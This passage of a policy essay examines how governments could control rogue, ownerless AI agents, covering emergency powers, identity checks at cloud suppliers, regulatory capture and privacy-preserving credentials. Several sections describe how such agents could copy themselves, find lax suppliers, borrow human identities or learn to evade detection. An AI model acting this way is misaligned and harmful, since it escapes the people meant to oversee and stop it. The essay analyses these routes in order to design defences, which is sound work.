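Higgs was right that emergency powers tend to outlast the crisis, though a determined effort removed nearly all of one such power, the bulk collection of phone records. Posner and Vermeule were right that this growth in powers is not inevitable, but they were too optimistic about how easily a government corrects itself. Ending bulk collection took a leak, a critical report, a lawsuit and a deadline.

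### An emergency that may never end

Unlike the world wars, terrorism has no definite end date, and presidents have kept renewing the national emergency that Bush declared three days after the September 2001 attacks. A rogue-AI emergency could be even harder to declare over. Authorities couldn't be sure they had found every copy of a dangerous agent, and even if they destroyed them all, someone could release another using the same open-weight model.

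A law that gave the government special powers "until the emergency ends" might therefore last forever. A fixed expiry date would still work, as it did with section 215, because Congress would have to vote again whether or not the threat had gone away. But collection under section 702 can continue for months after the law lapses, and supporters can try to attach a renewal to a bill that Congress feels it has to pass.

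If the danger is permanent, though, keeping the controls could be sensible. Aviation safety rules have outlasted the crashes that led to them, and nobody calls them a ratchet for that reason. Posner and Vermeule's argument about learning is therefore stronger for AI than for a war. A change in how a power is used would be a better warning sign than its age, for example if the police began looking for drug dealers or illegal file sharing with a system meant for finding rogue agents.

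Reviewers could apply the oversight board's test for the phone records to AI controls by asking how many rogue agents the controls had found that companies would otherwise have missed. The answer would be harder to interpret than it was for the phone records, where the board could at least look at real investigations and see what each agency had known. If a monitoring system found nothing for five years, its supporters could say it was deterring people from releasing agents, and its critics could say there had been nothing to find.

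Secrecy could also be harder to avoid. A government would have a good reason to hide its methods for detecting rogue agents, because agents could learn to evade methods they knew about. Outsiders would then have trouble judging the most intrusive part of the system, just as they did with the collection of phone records before 2013. The government could hardly hide a rule about licences or identity checks for 12 years, though, because many companies and customers would see it.

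The US government has used an emergency-style power against AI models once, in its order against Anthropic, and it dropped the restriction after 18 days. No court ruled on whether it had the authority, and the Commerce Department could send the same kind of letter again at any time. This fits Higgs's point about powers that sit unused.

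## Would the controls bind rogue agents or mainly everyone else?

Critics of many kinds of regulation object that it burdens the people who obey it, while the people it targets go somewhere it doesn't apply. This objection seems especially strong for rogue AI agents, which may ignore any law. An honest company would register its agents, keep logs and show its cloud supplier identity documents, while a rogue agent would look for a supplier that didn't ask for identification.

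A rule can be worth having even if honest people have to pay for it, as shops pay for locks. The objection to these controls therefore depends on the claim that rogue agents would escape them. Suppose an identity check costs $20 for each of a million customers. It is worth having if it prevents more than $20 million of harm, but it prevents none if every rogue agent gets what it needs elsewhere.

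Supporters reply that many of the proposed rules don't depend on agents obeying them. A requirement that agents register does, but a ban on selling cloud services to unidentified customers depends on the cloud companies, which have offices, bank accounts and something to lose. If nearly all of them comply, a rogue agent would struggle to rent a server.

### How many is "nearly all"?

Nanos, Nishball and Shen (2025), in *ClusterMAX™ 2.0*, counted 209 companies and projects that rent out AI chips, up from 124 about a year earlier. Suppose there are 200 suppliers, each with a 2% chance of being lax, meaning that it would accept a customer the others had refused. If the suppliers are independent of one another, the chance that at least one is lax is:

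1 − 0.98^200 ≈ 98%

To bring this down to 50%, only about one supplier in 290 could be lax on average, and to bring it down to 5%, about one in 3,900. No industry is likely to be that careful. With ten suppliers and the same 2%, the chance would be only 18%, but the number of suppliers is growing. Burch and Margulies (2026), who study the market for an investment firm, describe a wave of new, much smaller cloud companies, including the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer.

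Real suppliers aren't fully independent. If they all bought their identity checks from the same company, a forged document that fooled one would probably fool the rest.

### Why one lax supplier may not be enough

The calculation shows that an agent could probably find a server somewhere, but to multiply it would need many servers, at a price it can afford, from suppliers that stay in business.

Lax suppliers may not have many servers. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If 200 other suppliers shared the remaining 29% equally and four of them were lax, those four would own about 0.6% of the total. That is still enough for many agents that need one server each, but they would have to compete with existing customers. Burch and Margulies call compute the main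 bottleneck in AI in 2026. In a shortage, a supplier can fill its servers with honest customers and gains little by taking risks. Small suppliers would be more tempted if the shortage ended and they had empty servers to pay for.

Lax suppliers may also charge more, which would slow or stop copying by an agent with thin profits. Suppose an agent earns $250 a week and pays $200 for compute. It saves $50 a week, so after four weeks it can pay for a copy's first week of compute. If a lax supplier charges $240, the agent saves only $10 a week and needs 24 weeks. At $250, it can't afford a copy at all. These prices would have little effect on an agent that makes $1,000 a week from crime, so higher prices do least to stop the most profitable agents.

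Refusals can also slow an agent down. If 2% of suppliers are lax, an agent applying to them at random needs about 50 attempts on average to find one. Software can send 50 applications very quickly, but each one gives a supplier a chance to notice a false document. A string of refusals would look suspicious if suppliers told one another about them, but competitors often keep refusals to themselves, in which case the agent could keep applying.

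Regulators can search for lax suppliers too, by posing as customers who should be refused. Testing 200 suppliers ten times each would take 2,000 applications. If a lax supplier accepted such customers half the time, ten tests would have about a 99.9% chance of exposing it. Regulators could then fine it or ask chip makers to stop supplying it, provided it was in a country willing to cooperate.

### The experiment with anonymous companies

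Researchers have run a similar test on firms that sell shell companies (companies with no real business). International rules require governments to be able to find a company's real owner, but this usually depends on whether the firm that sold the company checked the buyer's identity.

For *Global Shell Games*, the political scientists Findley, Nielson and Sharman sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 of these firms in 182 countries. They posed as 21 invented consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially. In the basic version, the consultant came from a low-risk country such as Norway or New Zealand. Other versions suggested corruption or terrorist financing, mentioned the rules or the penalties for breaking them, or offered extra money to avoid the checks. The researchers assigned the versions at random so they could tell which details changed the firms' behaviour.

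In 48% of the replies, the firm didn't ask for proper identification, meaning a certified copy of a photo ID, and in 22% it didn't ask for any documents. Most firms never answered, but most of that silence probably wasn't a cautious refusal, since more than 90% of the silent firms also ignored an email asking whether they were still in business.

Even if non-replies count as refusals, a customer outside the United States had to approach only about 12 firms on average to get an offer of an untraceable company. Surprisingly, these offers were hardest to get in tax havens, where the average was 25.2 approaches, compared with 12 in developing countries and 7.8 in rich countries. No firm in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an untraceable company. It was easier to buy one from American incorporation services, as distinct from law firms, than from firms in any other country except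 Kenya.

Allred, Findley and colleagues (2017), in *Anonymous shell companies*, analysed a subset of the data, from 1,639 firms. Of the firms that replied, 35.5% in tax havens failed to ask for proper identification, compared with 51.2% in rich countries and 55.6% in developing ones. Developing countries did slightly worse than rich ones on this measure but better on the other, and tax havens did best on both.

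Tax havens depend heavily on selling companies to foreigners, and the Financial Action Task Force could ruin that business by blacklisting them. The United States, which had pushed for the rules, had little to fear from a blacklist and didn't license or supervise the firms that sold companies. Findley and colleagues report that several countries that did regulate these firms had near-perfect compliance records.

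Passing a law was not enough. Allred and colleagues found that official ratings of countries' laws on company ownership explained less than 4% of the variation in what firms did. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) found that a broader index of financial regulation explained 17%. It also reports a repeat of the experiment in 2020 and 2021, after many countries had tightened their rules. A customer then needed about 10 approaches, compared with 11 the first time. The two groups of firms weren't the same, so this doesn't show that things got worse, but there was no sign of improvement. Some of the new rules created public registers of owners that nobody verified, and the British register listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in "Heaven".

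The threat of punishment made firms stricter when it came from an agency they had reason to fear. Mentioning international penalties made no clear difference, but when emails to American firms mentioned the IRS, the share offering a company without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. Offering to pay extra cut the share of firms that asked for certified identification from about 19% to 14%, although it didn't increase the share that asked for nothing.

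### Would cloud companies do better?

The researchers didn't buy the companies they asked about, so some firms might have demanded documents later. That seems unlikely, because in an earlier study one of the researchers followed the process through to the last step with 45 firms, and none changed its requirements.

Cloud companies should be easier to discipline than sellers of shell companies, because they own expensive chips that inspectors can find and suppliers can refuse to replace. Almost anyone with a website can sell shell companies. But the US could repeat its record on shell companies. Its proposal for identity checks at American cloud companies has stalled, while its November 2026 rule puts new duties on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

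Large firms with compliance departments don't necessarily make better judgements. *Behavioral Institutionalism* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2021) describes a similar experiment with about 5,000 banks. This time the researchers set up real companies in places that ranged from New Zealand to Bangladesh, and asked the banks to open accounts for them. Fewer than a quarter of the emails got a reply. Most banks treated companies much the same whatever their country, and whether they had handled $500,000 or $30 million. Banks refused more often when a customer insisted on secrecy or had links to Pakistan, which the researchers used as a signal of terrorism risk. But they didn't check the risky customers they accepted any more carefully than the others.

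Findley, Nielson and Sharman suggest, in a summary of their study *Banking bad?* (2024), that banks follow fixed routines instead of weighing up each customer. If cloud companies did the same, they would ask a university and a suspicious new start-up for the same documents. Every honest customer would have to go through the checks, and a rogue agent with plausible papers would get no extra attention.

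### Where agents could go instead

Strict rules in one place can push agents into another. Five gaps matter most for AI, and some are less serious than they look.

**Open-weight models.** A rogue agent that runs a downloaded model doesn't need an AI company's permission, but it still needs hardware, so rules on cloud companies would apply to it. Banning new open-weight models wouldn't remove existing copies, and it would burden honest users, such as a hospital that wants to keep patients' data on its own computers. Ball, in Hyperdimensional, thinks people might even need more open-weight models to defend themselves against ownerless agents. The agents could use these models too, so whether this helps depends on who uses them better.

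Someone who owns suitable chips doesn't need a cloud company to run an agent. Epoch AI attributes a "significant minority" of AI compute to owners outside the largest cloud companies, the leading AI developers and Chinese customers. That group probably includes many ordinary businesses and small cloud companies, so its share isn't a measure of hidden hardware. An agent running on a private machine has a human host who can unplug it. If the host knows about the agent, the police can hold the host responsible. A hijacked machine is harder to deal with because its owner may not have noticed the agent.

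**Cryptocurrency.** An agent that is paid in cryptocurrency and can buy compute with it may never need a bank. Driving agents out of banks could then make them harder to trace, because banks know their customers' names and wallets have no names attached. Many cryptocurrencies have public records, which help investigators follow the money but don't necessarily show who controls it. Hadfield and colleagues think that extending customer checks across the whole economy would be onerous and hard to do evenly. They suggest instead that AI companies train their models to refuse to use cryptocurrency unless a human has told them to. This would cause honest users little inconvenience, but someone who modified an open-weight model could remove the training.

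A blacklist can put pressure on an uncooperative country that is small and depends on foreign customers, but it has much less effect on a large country or one already under sanctions. Export controls can stop such a country from getting new chips but can't switch off the ones it has. Still, a government that refuses to help the United States may not want ownerless agents on its own servers, since they could attack local companies too, so it may enforce similar rules while refusing to share any information.

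**People who lend their identity.** A rogue agent might persuade or pay someone to open an account for it. The documents would be genuine, so better forgery detection wouldn't help. Banks already have this problem with companies that use professional stand-ins as directors. Some stand-ins act for hundreds of companies without knowing what those companies do. Findley and colleagues found that about a third of the replies that asked for identification in the bank experiment didn't insist that it belong to the real owner. A supplier would have to check who controls the account as well as who opened it, and control is much harder to verify.

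However, an agent that borrows someone's identity gives investigators a person to question. The law can punish people who knowingly lend their names, which restores some of the deterrence that is missing when an agent has no owner. The threat of punishment would do less to stop people whom an agent had tricked. Suppliers could also limit how many accounts one person may open, so an agent wanting 1,000 accounts would need many helpers, any of whom might report it.

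An agent may need to get through more than one of these gaps. A downloaded model needs hardware to run on, and cryptocurrency only helps if someone will accept it for compute. If an agent needed both a lax cloud company and a lax payment provider, and had an independent 50% chance of finding each, it would have a 25% chance of finding both. A cloud company that accepts cryptocurrency and doesn't check who its customers are would meet both needs, so regulators should probably look for companies like that first.

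### Costs to agents and costs to everyone else

Some controls would hinder a rogue agent even if many suppliers ignored them, while others would mostly burden people who pose no threat.

| Control | Cost to a rogue agent | Cost to everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Closing accounts and freezing money quickly after evidence of harm | High, if the agent has no spare servers or funds | Low, except for customers accused by mistake |
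| Identity checks on people who rent servers | Moderate, because new accounts need new identities or helpers | A check for every customer, and more stored documents for thieves to steal |
| Suppliers telling one another about refusals | High if most take part | One wrong refusal could shut an honest customer out everywhere |
| Compulsory agent registration | Low, unless suppliers turn unregistered agents away | Paperwork for everyone who uses an agent, and less privacy |
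| Licences for large training runs | None, if the agent uses a model it can already download | Delay and expense for developers |
| Proof of being human on ordinary websites | Low, because the agent can use other sites or borrow an identity | A loss of privacy for almost everyone online |

Rules work best against a rogue agent when they apply to something it has to keep buying and when suppliers can act on evidence about a particular customer. Compute meets both conditions better than anything else an agent needs.

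Of these controls, identity checks for people who rent a single server have the most evenly balanced benefits and harms. At $20 each, checks on 125,000 customers would cost $2.5 million, which is cheap if they noticeably slow the spread of agents. The greater burden would fall on people without the right documents and on customers whose details were stolen. A government could limit both harms by starting with servers powerful enough to run a capable agent and exempting ordinary web hosting. It could also test suppliers with fake applications from the start, and drop the checks if suppliers kept accepting them.

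## Would licensing protect the largest AI firms from competition?

Identity checks would cost cloud companies money, and a large company could afford them more easily than a small one. Critics suspect that the biggest AI firms support licensing because it would hold back their competitors. Economists use the term "regulatory capture" for regulation that comes to serve the firms it regulates.

### How rules can favour large firms

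Suppose checking customers costs a cloud company $2 million a year for software, lawyers and compliance staff, plus $20 per customer. A company with 100,000 customers and revenue of $10 billion would pay $4 million, or 0.04% of its revenue. A company with 200 customers and revenue of $20 million would pay about $2 million, or 10%. The small company would have to raise its prices, accept a much lower profit or close.

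Licences limit entry more directly, because a company can't operate until an official approves it. A nine-month wait would be a nuisance for a developer that already sells several models, but a start-up spending $3 million a month would use up $27 million before it earned anything. A high compute threshold would exempt most start-ups, but not the few that had grown enough to challenge the leaders.

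Screening customers can also reveal a rival's plans to a cloud provider. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and develop their own AI models. They already know how much compute each customer uses, and under Egan and Heim's scheme they would also learn about the customer's owners and plans. A law could forbid compliance staff to share this information with colleagues who develop models, or it could have an outside body do the checks.

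### Evidence from Europe's data protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, shows how rules on a whole industry can affect small firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside suppliers that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and counting visitors. A week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15% for visitors from the EU. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained relative to other suppliers. Both changes had faded by the end of 2018, except in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

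The effect on apps looks larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of existing apps disappeared after the law took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. Many that disappeared had few users, so the fall in new apps is probably the greater loss. The law affected nearly the whole store at once, so the researchers had no good comparison group, and other changes in the store may explain part of the fall.

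*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compares companies in 61 countries by how much they sold to the EU. It estimates that the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, reduced exposed companies' profits by 8% on average. The effect was nearly twice as large for small technology companies, but the paper finds no significant effect on giants such as Google and Apple.

These studies are most relevant to rules that would cover many companies, such as agent registration or identity checks for every cloud customer, and are a poor guide to a licence that only five or ten developers would need. Google and Facebook gained ground on smaller rivals even though they had lobbied against much of the law, so the studies don't show that Google captured it.

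### Stigler's theory and its critics

The economist George Stigler thought such results were usually deliberate. He argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit. A government can give an industry subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes or fix prices. A few firms that each stand to gain millions have a good reason to lobby, while each customer loses too little to fight back. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, hadn't let in any new major carriers since 1938. He also found that in the 1930s, states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned many trucks and where railways had less to fear from truck competition.

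But in 1978, Congress opened the airline industry to new competitors, although most of the big airlines opposed it. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist, and David Moss, a historian, think people allege capture far too readily. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), they say a critic has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. They also distinguish "strong" capture, where the public would be better off without the regulation, from "weak" capture, where the regulation is still worth having but industry influence has made it less useful.

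Large firms can also benefit from a regulator that nobody has captured. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter argued that older drug companies may get quicker approval because the regulator knows them better. The same could happen with AI. The US government's testing centre has worked with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, so its staff would probably find those firms' next models easier to assess than a newcomer's first model.

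### What AI firms have asked for

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency that would license the most capable AI systems and could take the licences away. He also said that the rules shouldn't burden start-ups or open-source developers. In 2022, OpenAI had told European officials that its general-purpose systems shouldn't count as high-risk, which would have brought stricter rules, according to documents obtained by Time magazine. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous".

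In 2024, California's legislature passed a safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, although Stigler might have expected the largest companies to welcome it because few start-ups could have built such a model. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill, partly because it applied only to the largest models. In 2025, he signed a milder law requiring large developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic endorsed it, while OpenAI asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead.

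In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a campaign group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who opposed strict state rules. Complying with one federal law could cost small firms less than complying with many different state laws. But if Congress overrode the state laws and put little in their place, large developers would escape most regulation.

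Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak rules, no rules or rules that overemphasised some goals. Fifteen said that companies influenced which issues politicians discussed. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten influence over academic research, and nine companies' control over information. Seventeen interviews can't show how common any of this is, but they suggest that looking only for licences that keep out competitors would miss much of the industry's influence.

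### Microsoft's call for customer checks

Microsoft has supported licensing and customer checks more consistently. It called for both in 2023, and on 8 December 2026 its president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to pass an AI safety law in the first half of 2027. Under the law, the government would test the most advanced models before release and could block dangerous ones. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) says that providers should find out who is obtaining "frontier-scale compute", who ultimately controls it, and whether the customer's activity suggests serious misuse. It also says that every agent should have a distinct identity and an accountable owner.

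Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, thinks Microsoft's proposal looks like "pulling up the ladder on smaller rivals". Some details count against that. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that the company would exempt open-weight models from government testing because smaller developers couldn't meet the requirements. Smith also suggested limiting how much compute private companies can use at the frontier, and said that by 2029 or 2030 that compute might belong in a national laboratory instead of a company like Microsoft. A firm that only wanted protection would be unlikely to propose this, although a limit would bind the leading developers first and could help companies behind them catch up.

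Microsoft also has a commercial reason to prefer customer checks by cloud companies over restrictions on open-weight models. The News International's *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (2026) reports that Smith sees customer checks as an extra layer of protection for open-weight models. It adds that these models increase demand for cloud computing, because many more customers need somewhere to run them. Microsoft could therefore profit from renting out the servers and decide, within the law, who uses them.

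The effect on competition would depend on the compute threshold. Few small cloud companies rent out enough compute to train a leading model, so checks at that level would do little to protect Microsoft from them. A threshold low enough to catch an ownerless agent on a single server would be more likely to protect large cloud companies, because hundreds of small ones would also have to pay for compliance.

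By Carpenter and Moss's test, the case against Microsoft is incomplete. The company is clearly trying to influence legislation, but Congress hasn't passed any, and some form of customer check may well be in the public interest. How Microsoft reacts to changes that would remove its advantage, such as having an independent body do the checks, would be better evidence of its motives.

Regulation doesn't always help large firms. The June export-control order took two of Anthropic's best models off the market for 18 days. The following month, Brad Smith complained that Washington was regulating AI without transparent rules (Stan, 2026, *Brad Smith*).

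### Other people with something to gain

Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, organisations would keep inventories of their AI agents. Sabin lists Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox among the bill's supporters. Palo Alto Networks sells security software, and Infoblox sells tools for managing and protecting networks. GoDaddy, best known for selling domain names, launched a service for naming and identifying agents in 2025. All three could find new customers if the bill passed. Two groups that campaign on AI policy, the AI Policy Network and the Alliance for Secure AI, also support the bill.

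The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar alliance in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because the bans increased their sales. The bootleggers' profits didn't prove the Baptists wrong. Similarly, a security company's interest in selling inventories doesn't show that the inventories are useless, but it is a good reason to ask for evidence from someone who doesn't sell them.

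People who reject the charge of regulatory capture may have an interest too, especially if they work for an AI company. In Hyperdimensional, Ball expects some readers to dismiss his warnings as hype from American AI companies that want to shut down open-weight AI and "achieve regulatory capture". He answers that ownerless agents are inevitable, so banning open-weight models wouldn't solve the problem. One commenter complains about hearing this from people who work at the companies building dangerous AI. The essay doesn't mention an employer. Whatever Ball's connections, his support for open-weight models doesn't fit a plan to protect closed ones, though his identity system could still cost small firms more than large ones.

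### Nvidia's customer lists

A company can control who gets compute without a licensing law. Nvidia reportedly now requires "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that rent out its chips, to list their customers and each customer's capacity needs before it allocates any chips. It can also take chips back if a data centre is late. Both details come from *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report by the news site The Information. Nvidia declined to comment and hasn't published the requirements.

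*Nvidia builds a white list* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July Nvidia had more than halved the list of Asian customers allowed to buy its AI chips. In early November, Nvidia was telling data centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese companies, according to *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). After the US government announced its remote-access rule later that month, chip sellers went further and told neoclouds that they wouldn't supply any that rented even part of their capacity to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

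The government's rule starts at roughly 760 advanced chips, while the sellers' limit is zero. The sellers seem to be doing what banks did when they closed the accounts of whole groups of customers rather than risk a fine. The law encouraged the sellers' restrictions but doesn't require them to be this strict.

Faisal cites an estimate by the investment bank Jefferies that the rule will reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by between $44 billion and $62 billion next year, so Nvidia had little reason to want it. But while chips are scarce, the customer lists give Nvidia more power over the neoclouds. It can see which of them are growing and who their best customers are, and it decides who gets chips first. Nvidia has also made conditional commitments to buy up to $32 billion of services from neoclouds, and some neoclouds depend on its approval for income as well as chips. There is no public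 evidence that Nvidia has used the lists to favour one neocloud over another or to win customers for itself.

The lists would probably do little to help find rogue agents. A neocloud has to provide its list before it gets the chips, so the list will mostly name large customers who have reserved capacity in advance. An agent that rents one server six months later won't be on it.

A neocloud that Nvidia turns down has fewer protections than a company refused a government licence. Nvidia doesn't have to publish its criteria, give reasons or hear an appeal, and an antitrust lawsuit could take years. Supporters of licensing can fairly argue that without public control over compute, private companies may control it with weaker safeguards.

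### The lawsuit over a slowdown

AI companies could also restrict competition by agreeing to develop AI more slowly. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the case concerns an essay published six days earlier, in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down together for safety. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers say this was an illegal agreement that would give them less for their money. They want to represent paying customers across the United States.

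The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their case depends on whether four public statements amount to an agreement. Executives can support the same idea without promising one another anything, and American courts usually require more than similar behaviour as evidence of an agreement. The suit also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies said competition made it hard for any company to slow down alone.

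Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law, because they could use the exemption to stifle competition. President Trump objected to regulation for almost the opposite reason, saying it could drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

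AI companies that privately agreed to slow down might violate American antitrust law, but the law generally lets competitors lobby together, even for legislation that would reduce competition. If Congress then used licensing to limit how much compute each company could use, they would all slow down without having to trust one another. That could be good for safety, since a company that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. It could also keep the leading companies ahead for years, especially if the limits were based on how much compute each company already had.

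### Rules that would help new firms

Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act combines registration with duties on the largest platforms. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* explains that these duties would require social media, online shopping, personal finance and AI services to maintain interfaces for their users' chosen agents. Warner also wants to make it cheaper for consumers to switch services. Senator Warner's office (2026) says start-ups could then compete "on equal terms with the biggest tech companies".

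Amazon sued Perplexity, a much smaller AI company, in November 2025 over a browser whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users. Amazon has a legitimate concern about security, but it also has a commercial reason to keep out other companies' agents, because it has its own shopping assistant. Warner's draft would require Amazon to give access to registered agents that met the bill's conditions. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* suggests that independent agents could be a counterweight to the platforms by helping people find better deals and avoid manipulative website designs.

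Registration would still require time and money from a new provider, but would give it access to millions of potential customers. How much the provider benefited would depend largely on how easily platforms could refuse an agent for security reasons. If each refusal took a year to challenge, a start-up could run out of money even if its challenge was justified.

Customer checks could also be fairer to small companies. In the example above, suppose a shared service charged $100 per customer and spared cloud companies the $2 million in fixed costs. Both companies would then pay 0.1% of their revenue. The service could confirm that a customer had passed without telling the cloud company what the customer planned to build. It would have to protect its records and be hard to fool.

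| Design | Effect on new firms | Effect on an ownerless agent |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for very large training runs | Exempt most start-ups, but delay those close to challenging the leaders | None if the agent uses a model it can already download |
| Identity checks by each cloud company | Cost small cloud companies more in proportion | Make servers harder to rent |
| Identity checks by a shared service | Cost large and small companies about the same per customer | Make servers harder to rent, unless the agent fools the service |
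| Registration with guaranteed access to large platforms | Adds paperwork but opens up a large market | Keeps the agent off those platforms unless it uses a false or borrowed identity |
| Private checks by Nvidia | Let one supplier influence which cloud companies grow | Probably little |

A licensing law could reduce the advantage of established developers by giving officials a deadline and requiring them to explain refusals in writing. It could also fund tests for small applicants. Automatic approval after the deadline would prevent endless delays, but an overworked agency could then let a dangerous model through by default. Paying for enough staff to decide on time would be safer.

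## Could cryptography enforce the rules without mass surveillance?

A shared service that checked every cloud customer would hold files on all of them that hackers could steal and governments could demand. Cryptographers have worked since the 1980s on ways to check people without keeping such files. Their methods could limit how many accounts one person opens and let a company ban a customer whose name it doesn't know. But these methods can't stop people from lending their credentials to a rogue agent, or show what an agent intends to do.

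The cryptographer David Chaum worried that organisations could piece together someone's life by matching names and birthdays across their records. *Security without Identification Card Computers to make Big Brother Obsolete* (Chaum, 1985) proposed that people carry a small card computer that would give each organisation a different number for them. A bank might know someone as 451 and a shop might know them as 314. The card could turn the bank's certificate of good credit for 451 into one for 314, so the shop could see that the customer had good credit but couldn't ask the bank about them. Each organisation could still limit people to one number and hold them responsible for what they did under it.

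### One credential, step by step

Suppose a baker wants her AI agent to rent a server. The following scheme combines standard cryptographic methods, though no cloud company is known to use all of them together.

**Enrolment.** The baker's phone creates a long random number, s, and keeps it secret. An issuer, such as a bank or passport office, checks her passport and records that someone has used it to enrol. It then signs an anonymous credential, a digital certificate that can prove she is a registered person without naming her. The credential contains her identity number and s, but the phone disguises s before the issuer signs, so the issuer doesn't see it.

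When a user opens an account with a cloud company, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof instead of her credential. Such a proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Here the statement is "I hold a valid credential from this issuer." If the issuer has a million customers, the company learns only that she is one of them.

**One account per site.** The phone also sends a tag:

tag = H(s, name of the site)

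H is a hash function that is impractical to run backwards. The proof shows that the phone used the s in her credential. If she tries to open a second account, the company sees the same tag. Another company's name produces an unrelated tag, so the two companies can't use tags to match their records. The secret s has to be long, because a company could find a nine-digit one by trying all billion possibilities.

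**Revocation.** One company can ban her by blocking her tag. To cancel a stolen credential everywhere, the issuer can publish a list of cancelled credentials and require holders to prove that theirs isn't on it. But the issuer must then know which credential was hers. If it chose not to keep that record, it could make all credentials expire after, say, 30 days, so a thief could use hers for 30 days at most. Replacing a lost phone is also a problem, because the new phone would have a new secret and new tags. Someone banned by several sites could therefore claim to have lost a phone and start again.

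**Opening.** Finally, the phone encrypts her identity number and proves that it is the one the issuer signed. Five custodians share the key that can decrypt it, and any three of them can use it together. The method is easiest to picture as a curve:

f(x) = k + ax + bx²

The key is k, and each of the five custodians knows one point on the curve. Three points are enough to find the curve and therefore k, but infinitely many such curves pass through any two points, so two custodians learn nothing about k. If each custodian had an independent 10% chance of giving in to a bribe, the chance of at least three giving in would be about 0.9%. The escrow that Hadfield and colleagues propose relies on one neutral third party, which would be easier to corrupt.

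### When the agent rents a server

The baker's phone signs a permission that lets her agent rent one server until Friday and spend up to €500. The cloud company receives the permission, the proof, the tag and her encrypted identity. The company never sees her passport, so it has no scan for a hacker to steal.

If the agent attacks someone, the company can switch off the server and block the tag immediately, without knowing who she is. A court can then ask the custodians for her identity. If the custodians took ten days to respond, agents that doubled every three days could multiply tenfold, so the company should not have to wait for their answer before acting.

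An ownerless agent couldn't visit an issuer in person, so it would have to borrow a different person's credential for each account at a company. That is about as hard as getting past ordinary identity checks, but honest customers reveal much less information.

However, an agent with one borrowed credential could open an account at each of 200 cloud companies, and the companies couldn't tell that the accounts shared a credential. If the companies all used the same name, such as "cloud rental", to calculate tags, each customer would have one tag across the whole industry, and the companies could enforce a joint limit. But they could also track where every customer rented servers, which the separate tags were meant to prevent. A compromise would be to share only the tags of customers who rent many servers or have attacked someone.

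### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposed a similar system for showing that someone online is a real person. Its 32 authors came from OpenAI, Microsoft, universities and other organisations. Each issuer would give a person at most one credential, and nobody could trace that person's activity, even if issuers and websites shared all their records. Adler and colleagues thought AI couldn't pass as a human in person or break advanced cryptography, and the system relies on both limits.

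A person could still let an AI agent use the credential, which Adler and colleagues see as a useful way to show that a person is behind the agent. If that person ignored the harm their agent caused, websites could suspend their credential. But the credential wouldn't reveal whom to sue, so victims would need something like the custodians in the baker's scheme, and that would break the promise that nobody can trace a user.

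Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers to one, since a single issuer could shut people out of much of the internet. But someone enrolled with all five issuers that a site accepts could open five accounts there. This would loosen the limit on an agent's accounts, which may be acceptable in exchange for giving people a choice of issuer.

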